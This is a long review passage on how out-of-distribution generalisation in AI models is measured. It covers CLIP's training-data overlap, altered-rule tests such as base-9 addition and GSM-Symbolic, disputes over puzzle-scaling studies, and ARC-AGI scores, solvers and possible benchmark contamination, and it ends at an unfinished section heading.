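In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a payphone" and picking the closest. It lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most earlier models.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested whether CLIP's robustness came from the language or the images in its training data. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained some models on the captions and others on ordinary class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both groups had roughly the same accuracy on shifted sets, well below CLIP's. They also trained a model on a more varied collection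 of 15 million images with almost no use of language. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same collection. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the variety of its training images.

Varied training data could help a model handle new conditions by teaching it general features, or simply by including those conditions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to separate these explanations using LAION, a public collection of web images. They removed 8.3 million training images that resembled a set of test sketches more closely than anything in ImageNet did. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before the removal. They would have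 expected only about 14% from an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on the standard test, so close matches could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

But this method removed a sketch only if it resembled a test image, so many sketches remained. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a training set of 57 million natural photographs, from which an automatic filter had removed drawings, paintings and similar images as far as it could. A CLIP model trained on this set scored 17.8% on artistic images. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with artistic images, the score rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. Both models were trained the same way on the same number of images, so the difference came from exposure to artistic images.

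This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from having seen those styles in training. Some transfer occurred, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer artistic images to reach a given score. The relative loss from leaving out the artistic images was about the same at every training size from 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers expect this loss to persist in larger models, but they did not test this.

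The measure itself may also have overstated CLIP's robustness. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argued that ImageNet alone is a poor standard for models trained on other data. When they accounted for accuracy on several standard test sets, covering the training data of all the models compared, the robustness gains of CLIP-like models shrank.

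### When a test is really out-of-distribution

A test can use a category that was absent from training and still require little generalization. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 tasks in which the test materials had a chemical element or crystal symmetry absent from training. In one group of tasks, models predicted the energy involved in forming compounds of the missing element. The best neural network explained more than 95% of the variation in 85% of these tasks, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68%.

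The models could do this because they described elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. An element missing from training often lay between familiar ones, so the models could predict its behaviour by interpolating between known examples. They did poorly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, whose chemistry is less like that of other elements. In tasks where most test materials lay outside the range of the training data, more data or longer training helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Li and colleagues concluded that easy tests of this kind can exaggerate the benefits of scale.

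Whether a test is interpolation also depends on the model, and the same test can require more extrapolation from one model than from another. A language model that treated the symbols for elements as words, with no built-in information about which elements are alike, did worst on most of the missing-element tasks despite good standard accuracy.

Li and colleagues could examine this because they had the training data. Pretraining, the initial training on a large general collection, makes the check harder even in academic tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed's protocol for not addressing pretrained models, which may already have learned about the domain held back for testing. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues divided DomainBed's test data according to whether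 pretraining had already covered it well. Recent methods did very well on the well-covered part, but every method struggled on the rest. Outsiders cannot reliably make this division for a commercial model with undisclosed training data, nor can they retrain the model without the suspect images.

*Class-Aware Prototype Learning with Negative Contrast for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses ImageNetV2 and a set of ImageNet sketches as out-of-distribution tests for CLIP. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark meant to be out-of-distribution for models trained on web-scale data.

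According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, most benchmarks still use images similar to those in training, and accuracy may fall sharply on medical scans, charts and screenshots. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 40,000 pairs, each consisting of an object in an image and a category. They found that accuracy dropped notably even for common categories. Recognition was therefore still uneven in February 2026, some months before the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. They built the benchmark mostly automatically, with little human checking. When a model's training data is secret, a low score on the benchmark could mean that the images are unlike anything in that data, or only that they are hard to recognise.

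## Familiar problems with altered rules or wording

Even without access to a model's training data, researchers can take a problem the model solves well, change only its names, its numbers or its rule, and see whether the model still solves it. The reasoning needed stays the same, so a model that has learned the method should do about as well on both versions. It should do worse on the altered version if it has mostly learned the usual answers.

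These tests require less of the model than an unfamiliar game does, because the question states the altered rule and the model does not have to discover it. A large drop in performance would therefore suggest a problem with something more basic than exploration.

### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 kinds of task, including addition, which they set in base 9 instead of the usual base 10. In base 9, each column of a number is worth nine times the column to its right, rather than ten times, so the digits run from 0 to 8 and the number after 8 is written 10.

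To add 27 and 35 in base 10, a person adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, writes 2 and carries 1. The left column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 62. In base 9, the right column still adds up to twelve, but twelve is one nine and three units, so the person writes 3 and carries 1. The left column is again 6, so the answer is 63. The procedure is the same except that a column carries at nine instead of ten.

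Wu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each base. They chose base-9 problems whose answers all differed from the base-10 answers, so a model that added in base 10 anyway would get none right. When told to think step by step, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

A model could fail just because it did not understand what "base 9" meant. To check for this, the researchers asked an easier control question, which was to give the next number after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, but a model still counting in base 10 would answer 19. Half of the 200 control questions used numbers ending in 8, where the next number needs a carry, and half used numbers ending in 0, where it does not. A model that always counted in base 10 would therefore score 50%.

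GPT-4 scored 90%, so it mostly understood the rule it then failed to apply. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 scored 47.5% and Google's PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, about what they would have scored by ignoring the rule. Their scores of under 1% on the base-9 sums are therefore weak evidence about whether they could add in base 9.

Familiarity must explain part of the drop in base 9, because GPT-4 did better in base 8, which is common in computing, while base 9 is rare. It scored 60.2% in base 8 when told to think step by step. Without that instruction the difference was larger, at 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that sums have slightly more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10, which might make them harder, but sums in base 8 are longer still.

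Much of the drop disappeared, however, when the prompt included 16 worked examples. GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues emphasised that a gap remained and that additional examples helped less and less. But the examples closed about four-fifths of the original gap without changing the model's weights, so most of the initial failure cannot have come from an inability to carry out the procedure.

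### Other altered rules

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks with step-by-step reasoning. The last column gives its score on the control question for the altered version.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version | Control question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
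| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule is reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects in a room | Compass directions turn by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

In the chess task, half the openings were legal under the altered rule, so GPT-4's score of 53.6% is close to guessing, even though it could state the new starting places perfectly. In the room task, GPT-4 scored below the 16.7% expected from random placement, but PaLM-2 improved from 84% to 91% with the same rotation. Wu and colleagues suggested that the two models might have trained on different data and so become familiar with different conventions.

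They did not conclude that the models were unable to reason, and in their view a model can both reason and recite. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did better on the usual version generally did better on the altered one too.

These tasks appear not to have had a well-known rerun on models from 2025 or 2026, so the figures describe only earlier models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) applied the same idea to other problems, replacing a true mathematical rule in each with a false one and telling models to use it. Two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, showed what the paper calls a "performance collapse". Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% solvable, so faulty problems can explain only a small part of a collapse. But both models had received extra training on ordinary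 mathematics, which may have strengthened their tendency to use the true rule, and both were far smaller than the leading models of the time.

A June 2026 test suggests that a model's training method affects how well it handles altered wording. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) took stories about what characters think and want and reversed the right answer with small edits, such as changing "like" to "dislike". In two comparisons, models trained to imitate example answers lost 17.1 and 14.1 percentage points, while models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7.9 and 4.7. The researchers read through the second group's remaining errors and found that most came from edits that had left the right answer unclear.

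### Shuffled alphabets

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many analogy problems without any examples to learn from. One kind used strings of letters. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "ijk" should change to "ijl", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

The ordinary alphabet appears throughout a model's training text, so critics replaced it. Suppose a made-up alphabet begins q, m, t, b, x, k. If "qmt" changes to "qmb", then "tbx" should change to "tbk". The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but remembering the ordinary alphabet doesn't help. *Response* (2023) tested GPT-3 and people on such problems, and on others in which a letter moved two places instead of one. It used the human scores only to confirm that the altered problems were fair, and argued that a model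 with a general ability should do equally well with any alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell compared people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). As a control, they used Wu and colleagues' question about which letter comes next or before in the shuffled alphabet, and the models generally answered well. When the alphabet changed, people remained highly accurate on simple analogies, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. The contrast was weaker on more complex analogies because people and models both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet.

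*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) had already answered an earlier round of this criticism. It reported that a language model could solve the shuffled-alphabet problems when it could write and run code. Code can look up a letter's exact position in a list, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the order itself. The earlier failures may therefore have come from losing track of the order rather than from failing to see the analogy.

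This reply is persuasive about the analogies, since the model still had to work out what to compute. It is less persuasive about flexibility in general, because people solved the simple problems without code, and keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of coping with an altered rule. All of this evidence concerns GPT-4 and its predecessors.

### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

A milder change keeps the rule and replaces only the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school word problems, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions by adding conditions. In one question, a phone call costs less per minute after the first 10 minutes. One added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and another gives a discount on large bills.

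Another set of problems, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, tested 25 models. Three of them show the range of results:

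| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

GSM-Symbolic suggested that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The results only partly fit this explanation. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did as well with two extra conditions as with none. Only the addition of an irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy.

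The claim about new names and numbers has since been disputed on statistical grounds. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, that the original questions are a sample too. A score on 100 questions is uncertain, since a model that would get 90% right in the long run will usually score anywhere from 84% to 96%. Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not statistically significant if the original questions are treated as a sample, but they rejected that assumption. They replied that a true reasoner who can solve a problem should solve it again whenever only the names change, so any variation is a warning sign.

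Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original open models. Their analysis accounted for differences in difficulty between questions and for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not independent. Scores changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, which included asking for the answer as a computer program. These results undermine the claim that models in general do worse when the numbers change, but they don't prove that there was no drop, because a test built on 100 original questions can miss a small one.

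Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. Allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had examined arithmetic errors and thought they were unlikely to matter much. When they checked the calculations that the model Gemma2-9b-it had written out, 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the new versions. But this small difference compounds over several calculations. If a problem takes four, these rates would lower the share of problems with no arithmetic errors from 95.7% to 93.4%, a fall of 2.3 points, which is over a quarter of the model's 7.9-point drop.

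Arithmetic cannot explain the much larger drop on problems with extra conditions, but extra conditions make a problem harder for anyone. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell by 6%, then 21%, then 31% with successive clauses, whereas a fixed chance of error at each step would have produced the same percentage fall each time. This argument is suggestive at best because, as they noted, an added clause does not always add exactly one step.

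The irrelevant clauses are a more serious challenge, because they add nothing to the calculation. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, repeated this part of the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant-clause questions, so Opus wrote new ones. Accuracy fell almost as much as in the original study.

They then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 passed. One that passed mentioned a discount on purchases of 50 or more when the customer was buying fewer. One that failed added that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which a careful reader might well use to correct the score. With the remaining clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable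 from zero.

According to the post, GPT-4o, the best performer in the original study, also coped with the clearly irrelevant clauses. The result therefore changed more because of the questions than because of progress in the models. The post concludes that the models had reasonably guessed that the extra information was there for a purpose.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far. A language model filtered out the clauses it classified as ambiguous, and it may have removed those that lead language models to make mistakes, which would make the drop disappear whatever its cause. When Opus did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. The two models often classified the same clause differently, although the drop disappeared with either one. Some of Apple's published examples are also hardly ambiguous. In one, some of the kiwis are small, which doesn't affect how many there are.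 Another gave current prices and mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview cut the current prices by 10%.

An experiment in the original study also counts against the charitable reading. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two small models eight solved problems, each containing an irrelevant clause that the solution did not use. If the models had merely been unsure whether to use such clauses, the examples should have helped. Llama3-8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. The 2026 rerun used the standard examples, so it does not show whether newer models would learn from examples like these.

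### Larger versions of the same puzzle

Researchers can also keep the rules and wording the same and change only the size of the problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and gradually added pieces. They compared reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. They took this to mean that longer reasoning delays failure without removing the underlying limitation.

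But the length of the answer grows quickly with the size of the puzzle. The shortest solution for a tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. A solver who gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 without a mistake only 36% of the time. With 15 discs and 32,767 moves, the chance is almost zero. A solver's success rate can therefore collapse to zero even when the solver knows the method and almost never makes a mistake.

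*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised two further objections. Some answers were too long to fit within the models' output limit. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, so the scoring program marked models wrong for not solving them. The comment recommended checking that every puzzle can be solved and accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that generates the moves. Such a program would show that a model had the right method even if it could not write out every step.

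The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers. The first applies only where the full answer would not fit, so it doesn't explain failures on puzzles with short solutions. Both sides were discussing models from the first half of 2025.

### What a fair test would need

A drop in score counts against a model only when compared with how a competent solver would score, and most of these studies assumed that score without measuring it. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they tested no pupils. They acknowledged that people make mistakes too, but believed the variation would be extremely small. Wu and colleagues thought that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules when time was limited, though not necessarily if they had long enough to work and revise.

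Content affects how people reason too. In a 2022 study that Wu and colleagues cite, Dasgupta and colleagues described language models' trouble with premises that contradict common sense as a "human-like" effect. A drop from 98.8% to 82.7% on the logic task may therefore not distinguish a model from a person.

A better base-9 test would give people and models the same explanation and the same chance to write down their working. It could use sums with equal numbers of digits and carries in both bases, which would remove most of the difference in difficulty. It could also include base 8, to separate the effect of an unfamiliar base from the effect of any base other than ten. If people lost 5 points in base 9 and a model lost 60, added difficulty would be a poor explanation for the model's larger drop.

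For word problems, people should judge whether each edited problem has exactly one right answer before anyone sees the models' responses. The test should use many original problems, because 50 versions of each of 100 problems still cover only 100 problems. Testing several prompt formats, with and without code, would show whether a drop in scores comes from the reasoning or from the form of the answer.

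Lewis and Mitchell come closest to this standard, because they gave people and models the same altered problems and checked that the models understood the new alphabet. But the newest model they tested was GPT-4.

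## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, puzzles solved from a few examples

In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the solver has to work out each task's rule from examples, whereas the altered problems in the previous section state their new rule. Each task has at least two pairs of grids that follow the rule, usually about three, and a test grid to apply it to. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but the solver gets two attempts.

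All the evidence is visible from the start, which is why ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these tests as measuring "passive" fluid intelligence.

### A small task worked by hand

This invented task is written the way language models usually receive the puzzles, with a digit for each colour and 0 for an empty cell.

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
0 3 0     0 0 0       2 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 8
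0 0 0  →  0 0 0       4 0 0  →  2 0 0       0 1 0  →  ?
0 0 5     0 3 5       0 0 0     4 0 0       0 0 6
```

In the first example, the 3 moves from the top of its column to the bottom and the 5 stays where it is. This would fit a rule that moves everything in the top row to the bottom row, but the second example rules that out, because the 2 starts in the top row and stops in the middle, just above the 4. Both examples fit a rule that coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom row or land on another cell. Under this rule, the 1 in the test grid falls to the bottom, and the 8 falls one row and lands on the 6. The rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 0 8 and 0 1 6.

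A second rule also fits both examples: sort the digits in each column with the smallest at the top. It gives the wrong answer here because it puts the 6 above the 8. A person looking at colours would be unlikely to think of it, since no colour is larger than another, but a model that receives digits might.

### Core knowledge, hidden tasks and human solvers

To see that the cells fall, a solver needs to understand that an object stays the same object when it moves. ARC's designers call such ideas core knowledge and limit the tasks to them. Other examples are elementary arithmetic and basic topology, such as whether one shape is inside another. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), children typically acquire this knowledge before age four, and the puzzles require neither language nor facts about the world.

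The restriction is meant to make comparisons fair, because Chollet's measure of intelligence counts built-in knowledge against a system. Every solver needs the same knowledge to do the tasks, but solvers still differ in what they already know. A language model, for example, has read far more than any child but may have a poorer sense of space.

Official scores come from hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "private" tasks for final competition scores and 120 "semi-private" ones. The semi-private tasks have passed through the servers of commercial AI companies, so they may have leaked. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so scores on those are even weaker evidence.

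*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. More than 400 untrained people helped to calibrate ARC-AGI-2. Between two and ten of them attempted each task, and at least two people solved each task in the final set.

People can therefore solve all the tasks, but a typical person may not score 100%, because a task that only two out of ten people solved would still qualify. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an average human accuracy of 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. A model that scores 85% may therefore do better than most people but worse than the best.

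### What raised the scores

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks by program search. People wrote a library of small operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, and a computer tried combinations until one reproduced all the examples. The number of combinations grows quickly with program length, and a library of 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step programs and 10 billion five-step programs. Program search still remained the dominant method for the next three years.

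Language models grew much larger between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but their scores rose by only 5 percentage points. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the latest models of March 2026 did poorly when they could not reason at length before answering. These results are good evidence that more initial training is not enough by itself.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a 2024 system that reached 50%, compared with GPT-4o's 5%, by having GPT-4o write many candidate programs for each task. The method works because a program that fails to reproduce the task's examples must be wrong, so a solver can discard most bad guesses without knowing the answer. The two scores come from different test runs, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-4o could often produce the right rule somewhere among its guesses. A defender of scale can reply that the method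 needed a model that was already good at writing programs.

The next advance, test-time training, reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024. The solver adjusts a model's weights using the puzzle's examples, then answers. Because each puzzle has only a few examples, solvers make more by altering the puzzle. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of a grid, and swapping colours gives many others. If the worked example is turned on its side, the cells fall sideways, but they all still follow one rule.

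*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes this as a move from fixed solvers to ones that learn or search during each task. It favours Chollet's view that adaptation had been missing, although the winning model had also received extra training before the test.

Reasoning models came next, starting with o3's jump in score in December 2024. Their weights stay fixed during the test, but Chollet and colleagues interpret their written reasoning as a kind of program that the model improves as it works. Longer reasoning is not always necessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000.

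On ARC-AGI-2, scores started low again. By the end of 2025 the leading results were as follows.

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the 2025 competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $30.57 |

NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, used test-time training on a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). NVARC was scored on the private tasks, while Poetiq was scored on the semi-private ones. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the costs for Deep Think and Poetiq.

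Poetiq, a small AI company, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points without changing the model, at about 38 times the cost. Poetiq's software has a model write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, corrects errors and combines several attempts, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. One observer objected that this might not transfer beyond ARC. Poetiq conceded that the solver was specialised but said the system behind it was general. Chollet and colleagues had seen only specialised harnesses of this kind, and noted that such harnesses still need a model with enough knowledge of the subject.

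By July 2026, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% on both tests at low cost, according to the commentator Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. This rise is weaker evidence about the effect of scale than the flat years before it, because between 2025 and 2026 companies changed the initial training and the reasoning training together, and may also have trained on similar puzzles. An outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

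The last competition on ARC-AGI-2 ended with a similar score from a system anyone can download. The target was 85% on the private tasks, within the computing limits of Kaggle, the platform that hosted the contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed it in the results announced on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing for the Austrian non-profit Fields Model Initiative, won with 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, states that the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

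The result shows that solving the private tasks does not require a commercial model. It is weaker evidence that large-scale training is unnecessary, because open systems can start from models that have already had it. For example, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training open models for ARC-AGI-2, credits the published weights of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. The jump fits Chollet and colleagues' judgement in January 2026 that engineering had become the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles.

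### Small networks built for the puzzles

Some much smaller networks never had any general training at all.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's model (2026) | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |

CompressARC starts with random weights and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a correct rule makes the description shorter. In the worked example, the two output grids contain 18 digits, but someone who knows that the cells fall can work them out from the input grids.

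The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a set of internal working values. It updates the working values several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times.

Cognizant, an IT company, described the third network in a September 2026 blog post, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*. Its developers built the model to propose candidate answers for an evolutionary search, but it turned out to be more useful than the search itself. Training it from scratch on ARC data and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Its 76% score comes from the public evaluation tasks, so it is not directly comparable with scores on hidden tasks.

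Even a solver without a neural network can do fairly well. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used an evolutionary search for short programs and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, with 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with NVARC's solver, the search scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

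These results show that solving ARC puzzles does not always take a huge model. They also weaken the claim that a high score reveals a general ability to adapt. A network trained on many ARC tasks has practised the format and seen the elements that designers use to build new rules, such as falling objects and unfinished patterns. Even if the next puzzle has a new rule, the network has seen rules of that kind before. Under Chollet's definition, such a system should get less credit for its skill because the skill came from experience.

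This objection largely doesn't apply to CompressARC, because it learns from only one puzzle. But its designers built in some symmetries, so that certain changes to the input, such as swapping colours, produce the matching change in the output. These symmetries would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's definition.

All three networks did far worse on ARC-AGI-2. This could mean that their skill covers only a narrow range of rules, but people also need about ten times as long for those tasks, so lower scores don't prove it.

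### Gemini's knowledge of the colour code

Large commercial models may have practised on ARC puzzles too. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think's results, ARC Prize found a line in its reasoning that began "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The model had received the grids only as digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet 3 is green and 6 is magenta in the benchmark's own colour code. A model that matched ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right once in 90 attempts on average.

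Chollet and colleagues concluded that the training data contained so much ARC material that the model could recognise the benchmark from its format alone. They could not determine whether Google had included the material deliberately, and said they could not measure how much it had helped.

The line is good evidence that the model had encountered ARC, but not that it had seen the hidden tasks. It could have learned the colour code from the public tasks, which had been online since 2019, or from papers and programs that discuss them. Knowing that 3 is green would not by itself solve a puzzle. The greater concern is that the training data may have included enough similar puzzles to make the hidden ones routine.

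Researchers could estimate the benefit by giving a model new puzzles in both the usual digits and an unfamiliar set of symbols. A large drop in performance with the unfamiliar symbols would suggest dependence on the ARC format. The experiment would need a control like the one for base 9, though, because any unfamiliar notation may make a task harder.

### Seeing the grid or inferring the rule

Models may also score low because they can't see the puzzles properly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, point out that ARC puzzles become much harder for people too when the grids appear as lists of numbers. They tested this explanation on three related sets of visual puzzles. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler rules than ARC. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver finds what the drawings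 in one group share that those in another group lack.

Usually, a model receives all the images and then gives its answer. Wang and colleagues added an earlier stage in which a model described each image in words without seeing the others, so the descriptions could not contain a rule inferred by comparing images. A model then solved the puzzle from the images and descriptions together. When the same model did both stages, accuracy rose on all three sets. GPT-4o went from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, while LLaVA-1.5, a weaker open model, went from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE.

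In a further test on ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% when given GPT-4o's descriptions, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone. The better descriptions closed about 85% of the original gap between the two models.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to better perception, but the comparison does not quite show that. Writing descriptions also gives a model more text to work with before it answers, which can help it reason. The instructions also told the model to look for objects, colours and shapes, which may have directed it to the features that mattered.

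The researchers also read the models' reasoning and classified each failure by the earliest step that went wrong. On 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, GPT-4o made 39 perception errors and 5 reasoning errors without the descriptions, and 24 perception errors and 13 reasoning errors with them. This method favours perception as the explanation, because a puzzle that the model misread counts as a perception error even if the model would have failed to find the rule anyway. Assuming GPT-4o correctly perceived every puzzle it solved, it perceived 11 puzzles correctly without descriptions and solved 6 of them. With descriptions, it perceived 26 correctly and solved 13. Perception was the larger obstacle, but reasoning errors still made the model fail about half the puzzles it perceived correctly.

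The study used older models and did not test ARC-AGI itself. Beger and colleagues note that nearly all ARC evaluations give models the grids as digits rather than images, so the study also has limited bearing on the official scores. A model given digits doesn't have to identify colours, but it still has to work out which cells line up vertically.

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles covering 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", to measure the effect of format. They gave three reasoning models the same puzzles in both formats, with one attempt at each. People, who saw images, scored 73%.

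| Model | Digits | Images | Images, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

The rules were the same in text and images, so an inability to infer them can't explain the collapse. With images, the models often got the size of the grid wrong, and those with Python tools tried to compensate with image-processing software. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, had already found that GPT-4V, which accepts images, did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version of GPT-4.

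### Right answers from unintended rules

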